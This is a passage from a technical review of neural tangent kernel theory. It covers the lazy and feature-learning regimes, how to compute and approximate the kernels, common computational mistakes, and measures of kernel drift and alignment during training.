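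At each width, the test error changed from one level to another as $\alpha$ grew, and the change came at smaller $\alpha$ in wider networks. Geiger and colleagues shifted and stretched each error curve vertically and plotted it against $\sqrt N\,\alpha$, and the curves for all widths coincided. The crossover therefore lies at an output scale $\alpha^*$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so a network four times as wide can have half the output scale and remain equally lazy. The worked model has the same dependence, since for fixed targets and initial weights, $\rho$ depends only on $\sqrt N\,\alpha$.

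The proportionality does not determine the constant in front. In these experiments, the test error matched that of the frozen initial NTK when $\sqrt N\,\alpha$ was at least $10^3$. An ordinary network with $\alpha=1$ and width 1,000 has $\sqrt N\,\alpha\approx32$, and would need a width of one million to reach $10^3$. The network may still behave much like its kernel at 32, but the scaling law alone is not enough to confirm that.

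Deep in the feature-learning regime, the total change in the NTK followed a power law, $(\sqrt N\,\alpha)^{-s}$, with an exponent $s$ below 2 that approached 2 in deeper networks. A rough count of weight factors explains this. If each of the $L+1$ weight layers grows by a factor $g$, the output grows by $g^{L+1}$. The NTK is a product of two gradients, each missing one layer's factor, so it grows by $g^{2L}$. If the output must grow by $1/(\sqrt N\,\alpha)$, the NTK therefore grows by $(\sqrt N\,\alpha)^{-2L/(L+1)}$. This gives $s=2L/(L+1)$, which is 1 for the single hidden layer of the worked model and 1.5 for three hidden layers.

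Even a feature-learning network starts out linear. Geiger and colleagues identified a time proportional to $\sqrt N\,\alpha$ before which the kernel is nearly constant, so early stopping can leave a network closer to the kernel limit than the rest of its recipe suggests. They also found that the differences between networks trained from different starting weights shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ in both the kernel and feature-learning regimes, so agreement between wide networks is not evidence of a fixed kernel.

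In these experiments, fully connected networks mostly had lower error in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 had lower error with feature learning. Later researchers favour feature learning more. Simon and colleagues think the NTK limit is probably not the right one to study, because hidden representations do not change in it. Lavie and colleagues expect an adapting kernel to need substantially less data when the initial kernel suits the task poorly.

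### From recipe to expected regime

The table assumes targets of order one and inputs of ordinary size unless it states otherwise.

| Feature of the recipe | What to expect |
|---|---|
| NTK rule, $\alpha=1$, large width | Fixed kernel, with drift that shrinks as the width grows |
| Standard rule, learning rate lowered as $1/N$ | Fixed kernel in the limit; features can still move at ordinary widths |
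| Standard rule, same learning rate at every width | Outputs blow up once the network is wide enough |
| Mean-field scaling or µP | Feature learning at every width |
| $\alpha$ far above $1/\sqrt N$ on top of the NTK rule, initial output removed | Fixed kernel, even in a narrow network |
| $\alpha$ near or below $1/\sqrt N$ on top of the NTK rule | Feature learning |
| Initial weights multiplied by $\lambda$, in a ReLU network with $q$ weight layers and no biases | Same as multiplying $\alpha$ by $\lambda^q$ |
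| Targets multiplied by ten | Same as dividing $\alpha$ by ten, if the initial output is zero |
| A few neurons with a lasting share of the output | Feature learning even at infinite width |
| Adam or another adaptive optimiser | Ordinary kernel regression may fail even without feature learning |

The rows about scaling rules describe families of networks, and a single network belongs to many families. A network of width 1,024 with the NTK rule and $\alpha=1/32$ is also a mean-field network, because $\sqrt{1024}=32$. As the network is widened, it approaches a fixed kernel if $\alpha$ stays at $1/32$, but goes on learning features if $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. That choice doesn't affect how the network behaves at width 1,024, so $\rho$ or $\kappa$ is a better guide there than the name of the parameterisation. The name can suggest feature learning even when the kernel barely changes.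 For example, under mean-field scaling with a target of $y=0.1$, the kernel of the worked model grows by only 0.5 per cent at any width.

When the estimate is near 0.01 or near 10, the regime is usually clear. Between about 0.1 and 1, the regime depends on the constants that the scaling arguments omit, the length of training, and the small eigenvalues of the data. Large learning rates and weight decay can also change the kernel in ways that gradient flow does not capture. For estimates between about 0.1 and 1, one therefore has to compare the NTK before and after training.

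## Choosing a kernel and computing it

Each architecture has four kernels: the NNGP kernel, the limiting NTK, the initial NTK and the trained NTK. Papers often call each of the last three "the NTK", although they are different functions suited to different questions.

### Which kernel answers which question

| Kernel | Depends on | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP kernel | Architecture, initial variances | How do outputs vary over random networks before training, and what does Bayesian inference predict? |
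| Limiting NTK, $K^*$ | The same, plus the parameterisation | What do very wide networks of this type learn, on average over starting weights? |
| Initial NTK, $K_0$ | All of these, plus the width and the actual starting weights | What will this network learn, if its kernel stays fixed? |
| Trained NTK | All of these, plus the data, the targets and the training run | How would the trained network respond to a small further step? |

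The limiting NTK does not depend on a network's width or its particular weights. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, therefore recommend using the finite network's own kernel for any application to finite networks, and the limit only for questions about an architecture in general. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) takes an intermediate approach and estimates the mean kernel at a given width by averaging over many random initialisations. This averages out the variation between initialisations but keeps the effect of width. The error bar shrinks as one over the square root of the number of initialisations.

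A result for $K^*$ need not hold for $K_0$. In 2019, Arora and colleagues compared the two on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, using an 11-layer convolutional network without pooling. Kernel regression reached 93.1 per cent accuracy with the limiting kernel $K^*$, but 87.8 per cent with $K_0$ from random 128-channel networks. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, later found that $K^*$ was also more accurate on all of CIFAR-10.

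The trained NTK cannot predict training, because it already reflects the result of training. Mohamadi and colleagues computed kernels from CIFAR-10 networks at several points in a 200-epoch run, and kernel regression was more accurate with the later kernels than with the initial one. Training on the labels had changed the later kernels, so the gain in accuracy measures what the network had learned. The trained NTK is useful for studying changes near the trained weights, such as the effect of light fine-tuning.

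The NNGP kernel describes training only when gradient descent trains only the last layer. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues note that this gives exactly the NNGP kernel under the NTK parameterisation but not under the standard one, because the relative weight of the output bias differs. Without biases, the kernels from the two parameterisations are proportional and make the same predictions.

### The recursion for a fully connected network

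Both infinite-width kernels come from one pass through the layers. Take $L$ hidden layers with standard normal weights and no biases. Each hidden layer's activations carry a factor $\sqrt{c/N}$, where $c=1/\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]$ for a standard normal $z$. This constant is 2 for the ReLU, and for the ReLU it keeps the average squared length of the activations the same in every layer. Start from

$$\Sigma^{(0)}(x,x')=\Theta^{(0)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'.$$

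At layer $h$, let $(g,g')$ be a pair of Gaussian variables with mean zero, variances $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x)$ and $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x',x')$, and covariance $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x')$. Then

$$\Sigma^{(h)}=c\,\mathbb E[\sigma(g)\sigma(g')],\qquad \dot\Sigma^{(h)}=c\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(g)\sigma'(g')],$$

$$\Theta^{(h)}=\Sigma^{(h)}+\dot\Sigma^{(h)}\,\Theta^{(h-1)}.$$

After the last hidden layer, $\Sigma^{(L)}$ is the NNGP kernel and $\Theta^{(L)}$ is the limiting NTK.

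The gradient with respect to one weight matrix is the outer product of the activations from the layer below and the error signal from the layer above. For two inputs, the inner product of these gradients is therefore the inner product of the activations times the inner product of the backward signals. In the limit, the first factor is $\Sigma^{(h-1)}$, and the second has a factor $\dot\Sigma$ for every layer that the signal crosses. The recursion sums these products over all the weight matrices. The derivation needs care because the same random weights act in both directions, but Arora and colleagues prove for the ReLU that replacing them with a fresh draw in the backward pass does not change the limit.

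For the ReLU, both expectations have closed forms. If the inputs have length one and $u$ is the cosine of the angle between them, then

$$\kappa_0(u)=1-\frac{\arccos u}{\pi},\qquad \kappa_1(u)=u\,\kappa_0(u)+\frac{\sqrt{1-u^2}}{\pi},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is $\dot\Sigma^{(1)}$ and $\kappa_1$ is $\Sigma^{(1)}$. (The version of $\kappa_1$ in the appendix of Arora and colleagues has a misprint, $x/2$ in place of half the cosine.) A two-layer network, with one hidden layer and an output layer, has the NTK

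$$\Theta(u)=u\,\kappa_0(u)+\kappa_1(u).$$

For identical inputs, $u=1$, both functions equal 1 and $\Theta=2$. At $u=0.5$ the angle is $\pi/3$, so $\kappa_0=2/3$ and $\kappa_1\approx0.333+0.276=0.609$, which gives $\Theta\approx0.94$. For orthogonal inputs, $u=0$, the first term is zero and $\Theta=1/\pi\approx0.32$.

With these numbers, the two infinite-width kernels give different predictions from a single training point. If its target is 1, at an input 60 degrees away networks with all layers trained predict $0.94/2=0.47$ on average, and networks with only the last layer trained predict 0.61.

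For a second hidden layer, $\kappa_1(u)$ replaces the cosine, and the recursion gives $\kappa_1(\kappa_1(u))+\kappa_0(\kappa_1(u))\,\Theta(u)$. The three values become 3, 1.35 and 0.69. Omitting the factor $c=2$ makes the kernel smaller. With one hidden layer it is exactly half as large, which doubles the training time but leaves the final predictions unchanged.

### Convolutions, attention and several outputs

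In a convolutional network, the recursion runs on pairs of pixel positions instead of whole inputs. Each layer applies the same two expectations at every pair of positions, then sums over the patch that the filter covers. If the network flattens its last feature map, the kernel depends only on matching positions in the two images, and the compute grows with the number of pixels $D$. Pooling mixes positions, so the kernel depends on every pair and the compute grows as $D^2$, which is about 2.5 billion for a 224-by-224 image.

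An infinite network's kernel can take longer to compute than a finite network's. Novak and colleagues report that one entry of the limiting kernel of a 20-layer network with pooling, for a pair of CIFAR-10 images, took 0.002 to 0.003 seconds on a V100 GPU. The corresponding entry for a finite 128-channel network took at most 0.000014 seconds. The CIFAR-10 training set has 1.25 billion distinct pairs, so the whole matrix would take at least 29 days for the infinite network and about five hours for the finite one.

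Novak and colleagues list attention in its standard parameterisation among the components without a closed-form limiting kernel, along with max-pooling, softmax, tanh and several kinds of normalisation. For tanh, one can evaluate the two-dimensional Gaussian integrals numerically. For a standard transformer, the practical choice is the initial NTK, which exists for any differentiable function, or its average over seeds. Novak and colleagues computed the initial NTK for vision transformers built for ImageNet, using random arrays the size of ImageNet images as inputs.

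With $C$ outputs, each pair of inputs has a $C\times C$ block of kernel values, one for every pair of outputs. When the last layer is fully connected, the limiting block is a multiple of the identity, so one $n\times n$ kernel serves all the outputs. A finite network's block is dense. Let $W$ be the last weight matrix and $g(x)$ the activations that it multiplies. With no scaling factor in the last layer, the block is

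$$W\,K_g(x,x')\,W^\top+\big(g(x)\cdot g(x')\big)\,I,$$

where $K_g$ is the NTK of the layers below. Random rows of $W$ are nearly orthogonal, which is why the off-diagonal entries shrink relative to the diagonal as $1/\sqrt N$ at initialisation, but training can align the rows. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 has that many outputs at each position, and therefore 2.5 billion kernel entries for a single pair of positions.

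### Cross-entropy and Adam

Cross-entropy leaves the kernel as it is and only replaces the residual with $p-y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a one at the correct class. With a fixed kernel the outputs then follow

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,(p_i-y_i).$$

With cross-entropy loss, the softmax probabilities $p$ depend nonlinearly on the outputs, so the matrix exponential no longer solves the training equation, and one has to integrate it numerically. The classes are coupled through $p$ even if the kernel treats them separately. Near a given prediction, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ multiplies the kernel and scales the speed of learning. Its nonzero eigenvalues are 0.1 when ten classes are equally likely, and they fall towards zero as the network becomes confident. If the model can separate the data, the outputs grow without bound. Kernel regression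 on the class labels is the solution for squared loss, and at best a rough approximation to a network trained with cross-entropy.

The optimiser can change the kernel itself. If each parameter has its own step size, collected in a diagonal matrix $D_t$, the chain rule gives

$$K^D_t(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top D_t\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

in place of the plain NTK. With a constant $D$, the formulas for the linearised network would carry over to this kernel. Adam computes $D_t$ from the recent gradients, which depend on the residuals. On its first step, apart from a tiny stabilising constant, it moves every parameter by the learning rate in the direction that the sign of the gradient gives. Multiplying all the residuals by ten leaves that step exactly as it was, whereas any kernel formula would make the outputs move ten times as far. This is the nonlinearity behind the operator regime of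 *Tensor Programs IVb*. Over a short stretch of training in which $D_t$ barely changes, one can still use $K^D$ with the recorded step sizes, allowing for Adam's momentum. Ordinary momentum on plain gradient descent is harmless here: it alters the timing but not the kernel or the end point of the linearised network.

### What the full matrix costs

For $n$ inputs, $C$ outputs and $P$ parameters, the direct method computes $nC$ gradients of length $P$ and takes all their inner products. This needs about $n^2C^2P$ multiplications and storage for $n^2C^2$ kernel entries.

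For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with ten classes and a network of 10 million parameters, the kernel matrix has 500,000 rows and $2.5\times10^{11}$ entries. Mohamadi and colleagues put its size at over 1.8 terabytes in double precision. Computing the inner products takes $2.5\times10^{18}$ multiplications, or half that using symmetry. The gradients would fill 20 terabytes in single precision, so programs compute them in blocks and discard each block after use.

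*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mahowald, Bell and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of at least $4.2\times10^{19}$ operations and $1.69\times10^{12}$ entries for the kernel of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. These figures match $n^2P$ and $n^2$, so they cover only one output. The full kernel for 1,000 classes would need a million times as many operations and entries.

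Some of the computing time can be saved without approximation. In a fully connected layer of width 1,000, the gradient has a million entries, but it is an outer product, so the inner product of two such gradients can be computed by multiplying two inner products of length 1,000. Novak and colleagues extend this idea to general networks with a method they call structured derivatives. It saves time and working memory, but the finished matrix is the same size.

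### Cheaper kernels and their errors

The usual first step in reducing the kernel's size is to keep one output, or the sum of all outputs divided by $\sqrt C$, and use the resulting $n\times n$ kernel for every class. On CIFAR-10 this cuts the matrix to about 18 gigabytes. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for a fully connected ReLU network at initialisation, the relative error for a given pair of inputs is of order $1/\sqrt N$. They have no such theorem for trained weights. In their experiments on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the norms and largest eigenvalues of the sum kernel and the full kernel grew further apart during training, but the two kernels' regression predictions nearly agreed after 50 epochs. They do not explain why. They also suspect that the sum works better than a single output once a network has trained. With cross-entropy there is reason to doubt this, because the entries of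 $p-y$ add up to zero, so the loss gradient with respect to the outputs has no component along their sum.

Random projection reduces $P$ instead. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces each gradient to $k$ numbers and preserves inner products on average. For a Gaussian matrix, the typical error of a kernel entry is between $1/\sqrt k$ and $\sqrt{2/k}$ times the product of the two gradients' norms. With $k=10{,}000$, that is about 1 per cent of a diagonal entry, which may be larger than the entry for two unrelated inputs. The small eigenvalues are distorted most, and if $k$ is less than the number of rows, some of them become exactly zero.

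Many calculations don't require forming the kernel matrix. You can multiply it by a vector $v$ with one backward pass, which computes the $v$-weighted sum of the gradients, and one forward-mode pass, which computes the derivative of the outputs in that direction. Using only these products, the conjugate gradient method solves the regression and power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue. Both methods use the exact kernel, so the only errors come from rounding and stopping early. The number of products conjugate gradients needs grows with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For a condition number of a million, the standard upper bound is several thousand passes through the data.

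Subsampling reduces $n$. The plainest version computes the kernel on a few dozen or a few hundred inputs, which is enough to estimate typical entries but flatters the conditioning: the smallest eigenvalue of a submatrix is never below that of the full matrix, and the largest is never above it. The Nyström method uses a subset $M$ to approximate the rest,

$$K(X,X)\approx K(X,M)\,K(M,M)^{-1}K(M,X).$$

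The Nyström approximation estimates the full kernel from a subset of the inputs. Mahowald and colleagues bound its error by the overall size of the gradients times the size of their component outside the span of the subset's gradients. The approximation is good when a few eigenvalues dominate, but it does not capture directions outside that span. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) combines it with the one-output kernel. Mahowald and colleagues also synthesise a small set of inputs for the approximation and add projection, and they report savings of up to a factor of 100,000 on an image classification task. They use the kernel at trained weights, so their savings may not carry over to the NTK at initialisation.

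### Software

The main dedicated library is Neural Tangents, which is written for JAX, a Python framework for numerical computing. It derives the limiting NTK and the NNGP kernel automatically, but only for networks built from its own layers, so a model written in another library has to be rewritten first. Its finite-width functions accept any differentiable JAX function and can choose the exact algorithm that needs the least compute. As of 2022, Novak and colleagues had not tested these functions with compiled loops or gradient checkpointing, both common in large models. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* still builds its networks from the library's layers.

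PyTorch users can compute the finite kernel with `torch.func` (formerly a separate package, functorch). It supports the direct method and matrix-free products, but structured derivatives were hard to port to PyTorch in 2022. Users can also compute the kernel in blocks with ordinary automatic differentiation. *Neural Tangent Kernels for Complex Genetic Risk Prediction* (2025) does this for networks of width 2,000. None of these tools gives a closed-form limiting kernel for an arbitrary model.

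### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is computing the kernel in the NTK parameterisation for a network trained in the standard one. Let $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the initial variances of the weights and biases, and let $S$ be the mean product of the activations entering a layer. That layer's own parameters contribute $\sigma_w^2S+\sigma_b^2$ to the kernel in the NTK parameterisation and $NS+1$ in the improved standard parameterisation of Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. With $S=1$, $\sigma_w^2=2$, $\sigma_b^2=0.1$ and $N=512$, the bias supplies 4.8 per cent of this contribution in the NTK parameterisation and 0.2 per cent in the improved standard one. The overall scale differs by a factor of more than 200, so a learning rate copied from one to the other gives predicted training times that are far too long or too short. Such errors can be caught by computing $K_0$ from the training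 code by automatic differentiation at several widths and checking that it approaches the formula as the width grows.

Another mistake is to leave out the network's random initial output. Plain kernel regression on $y$ gives the average prediction over starting weights, and a single network can be far from it. For the same two-layer ReLU kernel, with one training point of target 1 and a test input at right angles to it, the average prediction is 0.16, but the standard deviation between trained networks is 0.96, nearly all of it left over from initialisation. A comparison with one real network should therefore keep the $f_0$ terms of the linearised solution or subtract the initial function from the network before training.

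Errors from poor conditioning are harder to notice. For two unit inputs a small angle $\delta$ apart, the eigenvalues of the two-layer NTK matrix are about 4 and $\delta/\pi$, so at $\delta=0.001$ the condition number is roughly 12,600. For the NNGP kernel, the smaller eigenvalue is about $\delta^2/2$, and the condition number is 4 million. Single precision has about seven significant digits, so a few near-duplicate images can leave a solution with no correct digits. In the experiments of Mohamadi and colleagues, the smallest eigenvalue of a convolutional network's full kernel was close to zero, while that of the sum kernel stayed above 0.001, so the two condition numbers were very different. A finite network's matrix is also singular whenever $P$ is smaller than $nC$.

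Double precision helps, as does adding a small ridge $\epsilon$ to the diagonal. The ridge also changes the model, which then fits only a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\epsilon)$ of a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$, much as if training had stopped at a time of about $1/\epsilon$. The results should therefore include the value of $\epsilon$ and a check that the conclusions hold when it changes tenfold. Rescaling the kernel needs similar care. *Neural Tangent Kernels for Complex Genetic Risk Prediction* sets every diagonal entry to one before using the kernel as a measure of genetic similarity. Unless the diagonal was already constant, the rescaled kernel no longer describes how the original network trains.

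## Measuring whether training left the kernel unchanged

When it is unclear from the recipe whether the kernel will change, one has to train the network and measure. Three tests that need little compute compare the NTK before and after training. A fourth, which needs more, is to train the linearised network on the same data in the same way and compare its outputs with those of the original network on held-out inputs. This comparison is enough for most uses, because those outputs are usually what a kernel analysis is meant to predict.

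### Relative drift

Choose a fixed set of probe inputs before training, and let $K_t$ be the NTK matrix on them at step $t$. The relative drift is

$$\text{drift}(t)=\frac{\|K_t-K_0\|_F}{\|K_0\|_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With 256 probe inputs, one output and 10 million parameters, the gradients fill about 10 gigabytes and their inner products take $6.6\times10^{11}$ multiplications, which is seconds of work for a GPU. Some of the probes should be held-out inputs, because predictions also depend on the similarities between test and training points.

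Kernel regression with $K_0$ can predict the final network exactly even when the drift is large. Suppose the kernel changes only in size, so that $K_t=g(t)K_0$ for some positive function $g$. The residuals then follow $dr/dt=-g(t)K_0\,r$, which is the fixed-kernel equation with time rescaled by $g(t)$. Training follows the same path at a different speed and ends at the same function. This holds even if the kernel doubles, which gives a drift of 1.

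A small drift can also mislead, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the norm. Suppose there are 100 probe inputs, half with target 1 and half with target −1. Suppose also that $K_0$ has an eigenvalue of 100 along the constant vector, as a kernel with large positive similarities between all inputs might, and 1 in every other direction. If training raises the eigenvalue along the target vector from 1 to 11, the network learns the target eleven times as fast as before, but the drift is only 0.10. A small drift is therefore consistent with a nearly frozen kernel but doesn't establish one. *Empirical Characterization of Learning Geometry in Hybrid Quantum Forecasting Models* (2026), which uses this measure to compare quantum and classical models, interprets small drifts this way.

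### Cosine distance between kernels

To ignore changes of scale, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, treat the two matrices as long vectors and measure the angle between them:

$$S(t)=1-\frac{\langle K_t,K_0\rangle_F}{\|K_t\|_F\,\|K_0\|_F}.$$

The inner product in the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Computing $S$ takes the same amount of compute as computing the drift, so it makes sense to compute both. The doubled kernel has $S=0$ and a drift of 1. $S$ is the relevant measure for the final predictor, while the drift is relevant for anything that depends on training time, such as early stopping.

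In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. When the networks had few layers relative to their number of channels, the cosine distance was small but the relative drift was of order one, so training had mostly scaled the kernel up or down. In comparable fully connected networks, the relative drift was also small for two of the three initial weight variances tested.

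A small value of $S$ can correspond to a much larger relative change in the kernel. If $c=1-S$ is the cosine, the relative difference that remains after the best possible rescaling is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so a distance of 0.01 still leaves a difference of 14 per cent. Dominant eigenvalues can also keep $S$ small when the rest of the kernel changes. In the example with 100 probes, $S$ is only 0.005, but it rises to 0.26 when the row and column means are subtracted from both matrices to remove the constant direction. It is therefore worth computing $S$ with and without this centring. With one probe input, the matrix is a single number and $S$ is always zero, however much the kernel grows.

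Some papers apply the cosine to the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of parameter gradients that gives the kernel $K=JJ^\top$. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) reports substantial Jacobian drift in a shallow network trained with added noise, and takes it as evidence against lazy training. But applying the same rotation to every gradient in parameter space changes $J$ and leaves $K$ unchanged. A stable Jacobian direction implies a stable kernel up to scale, but if the direction changes, one also has to check the kernel or the outputs before drawing a conclusion.

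### Alignment with the targets

Neither distance shows whether the kernel has moved towards the task or merely wandered. For that one computes the kernel-target alignment,

$$A(t)=\frac{y^\top K_t\,y}{\|y\|^2\,\|K_t\|_F},$$

where $y$ is the vector of targets on the probe inputs. It reaches 1 when the kernel is a multiple of $yy^\top$, which means that inputs count as similar exactly to the extent that their targets agree. In the example with 100 probes it rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so it picks up a change that both distances nearly missed. The numerator needs no kernel matrix: it is the squared length of the $y$-weighted sum of the gradients, which takes one backward pass.

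Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, also measure the share of the target $y$ that lies along each of the kernel's eigenvectors $u_k$, given by $(y^\top u_k)^2/\|y\|^2$. The shares add up to 1, and if those of the leading eigenvectors grow, the kernel has become better aligned with the target.

Feature learning has to be judged by the change in alignment during training, since a high final alignment may only reflect an initial kernel that already suited the task. The kernel can also change while alignment stays constant, because changes in directions unrelated to $y$ do not affect the numerator. With unbalanced classes, part of $y$ lies along the constant vector and aligns with the kernel's mean regardless of learning, a problem that centring also helps with.

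### The linearised network as a control

Copy the starting weights into the linearised network and train it with the same loss, minibatches, learning rate and number of steps as the real one. On a set $X_*$ of held-out inputs, compute

$$G=\frac{\|f_T(X_*)-f^{\rm lin}_T(X_*)\|}{\|f_T(X_*)-f_0(X_*)\|},$$

where $T$ is the last step. The denominator is the total change that training made to the outputs. A $G$ of 0.05 means that the linearisation misses 5 per cent of it, and at $G=1$ the linearised network predicts no better than the assumption that training did nothing. Each linearised step needs a forward-mode derivative as well as a backward pass, so the control run more than doubles the cost of the experiment. For squared loss and a small training set, the closed-form solution can replace it.

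The inputs must be held out because any two networks that fit the training targets agree on the training inputs, whether or not their kernels changed during training.

A large $G$ at the same step may be due solely to a change in the kernel's scale, which puts one network ahead of the other in training. Comparing the two at the same training loss tests for this. If the gap closes, the linearisation predicts the path correctly but gets the timing wrong. The linearised network may also diverge, because the initial kernel fixes its largest stable learning rate, while the real network can move to weights where the same rate is stable. When this happens, the real network has left the fixed-kernel regime. Retraining the linearised network at a lower rate prevents the divergence but tests a different training recipe.

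If both networks were trained with the Adam optimiser, a small gap $G$ justifies the linear approximation but not the ordinary kernel regression formula.

### Why equal accuracy proves little

Many comparisons of networks with kernels report only test accuracy, which does not determine how often their predictions agree. Two ten-class classifiers that each get 10 per cent of the test inputs wrong can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs, if they make the same mistakes, to 20 per cent, if their mistakes never overlap.

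Fort and colleagues turn the disagreement into a usable scale. For error rates $p$ and $p'$ and $C$ classes, classifiers that err independently would disagree on a fraction

$$Z=p(1-p')+p'(1-p)+pp'\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the inputs, which is 18.9 per cent in the example. Dividing the observed disagreement by $Z$ gives 0 for identical predictions and 1 for unrelated errors. If the real and the linearised network have equal accuracy and score near 1, then the linearised one explains how hard the task is and almost nothing about which inputs the real network gets wrong.

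Accuracy can be insensitive to changes in the kernel. In the convolutional networks of Matveev and colleagues, it stayed near 0.9 for nearly all combinations of depth, width and initial variance, although the rotation of the kernel varied widely. Predicted labels are also a coarse measure, since two networks can choose the same class with very different confidence. For regression, or for claims about uncertainty, one should compare the networks' outputs.

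### Sweeping output scale and width

A sweep tests whether the errors shrink as the theory predicts. One can sweep the output scale by subtracting the initial function, multiplying the output by $\alpha$, and dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ so that the outputs still learn at the same speed. In the fixed-kernel regime, a tenfold increase in $\alpha$ should reduce $G$ about tenfold. If the trained outputs at $\alpha$ and $10\alpha$ already agree on held-out inputs, the original network was close to its kernel. This check requires no linearisation code.

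A width sweep measures the kernel's drift in networks trained at widths such as $N$, $4N$ and $16N$. The drift should shrink as width grows under the NTK rule and stay roughly constant under mean-field scaling, so the sweep needs a stated rule for how the initial weights and the learning rate change with width.

Even three widths with three seeds each require nine full runs, plus nine controls. Large values of $\alpha$ also magnify rounding errors. At $\alpha=10^4$, a single-precision error of $10^{-7}$ in the network becomes $10^{-3}$ in the output. A gap that stops shrinking at large $\alpha$ may therefore be only rounding error.

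### Small weight changes in a µP network

Measuring how far the weights moved cannot replace measuring the kernel, because as the width $N$ of a hidden layer grows, this movement can shrink to zero even though training still changes the features.

Take an $N\times N$ weight matrix $W$ whose initial entries have variance $1/N$. Its Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt N$. Let $h$ be the activations that enter the layer, with entries of size one, and let $u$ be a vector of the same kind that gives the direction in which training pushes the layer's outputs. Under µP, the total update is of the form

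$$\Delta W=\frac{u\,h^\top}{N}.$$

The update $\Delta W=uh^\top/N$ has Frobenius norm $\|u\|\,\|h\|/N=1$, while the initial weights have norm $\sqrt N$, so the relative change is $1/\sqrt N$, or 1 per cent at width 10,000. Yet the update changes the next layer's inputs by $\Delta W\,h=u\,\|h\|^2/N=u$, which is of order one for every neuron at any width. The initial weights have a large norm because they are random and spread over all $N$ directions, whereas the update acts only along the direction of the incoming activations $h$.

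Under the NTK rule the same calculation gives a relative weight change of $1/N$ and a feature change of $1/\sqrt N$. The weight change shrinks with width under both rules, so it is better to measure the features directly, for instance with $\|h_t-h_0\|/\|h_0\|$ on the probe inputs. Comparing the largest singular values of $W$ and $\Delta W$ also works, because they are about 2 and 1 at every width.

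Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) encountered a version of this problem in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, where they used the NTK rule and let width, input dimension and number of examples grow in proportion. They proved that gradient descent on the first layer moves the weights by a distance of order $\sqrt N$ at most, which is negligible against an initial norm of order $N$. They note that this does not rule out a single outlying eigenvalue aligned with the target. In their experiments with 2,000 examples and width 1,500, stochastic gradient descent at a high learning rate produced such an outlier, and the test error was 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the lazy predictor. The weights also moved far in that run, so it does not show how little movement would be enough to produce such an outlier.

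### Silent alignment

A trained network can also be a kernel machine even though its kernel changed during training. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found this in networks that start from very small weights. Because the output is a product of weights from several layers, it stays near zero while the weights are still small, and the loss hardly falls. During this period, however, the weights already grow faster in directions useful for the task, which aligns the kernel with the target. Once the output is large enough to fit the data, the kernel changes only in scale.

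They worked out the timing for a linear network with one hidden layer. Let $\sigma$ set the size of the initial weights, $s$ the strength of the target signal and the unit vector $\beta$ its direction. If the training inputs are white, meaning that they vary equally in all directions, the kernel takes the form

$$K_t(x,x')\approx u(t)^2\,\big[x\cdot x'+(\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x')\big]$$

after a time of about $1/s$. The second term in the bracket comes from the data. The function $u(t)$ stays small until about $(1/s)\log(s/\sigma^2)$ and then rises as the network fits the targets. With $s=1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, fitting starts at about $t=9$, well after the kernel has turned.

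The network's output is still near zero when the kernel reaches its final direction, and after that only the kernel's size changes. By the argument about rescaled clocks, the trained network therefore performs kernel regression with the trained NTK. In a nonlinear network, regression with the initial NTK generally gives a different result. Atanasov and colleagues checked this with a two-layer ReLU network and 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The alignment settled at around $t=50$, and the loss began to fall at around $t=300$. Regression with the final NTK reproduced the network's predictions on test images well, but regression with the initial NTK did not.

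Someone who saved the first checkpoint at $t=100$ would wrongly call the run lazy, because the cosine distance between the kernel at that point and the kernel at the end of training is almost zero, even though nearly all the loss reduction happens in between. A good match between the network and regression with its trained NTK is not evidence of laziness either. Only a comparison with the kernel at step zero can distinguish lazy training from training that changed the kernel.

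The effect depends on the data. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the first layer initially aligns with directions that combine high variance and relevance, and must then change direction while the loss is falling. On unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the final NTK therefore described the trained network less accurately, though still much better than the initial NTK did.

### How kernels moved in standard image networks

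In 2020, Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel through complete training runs on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections, with and without batch normalisation. They also trained WideResNet-16-4, a wider network of the same family, and a plain six-layer convolutional network.

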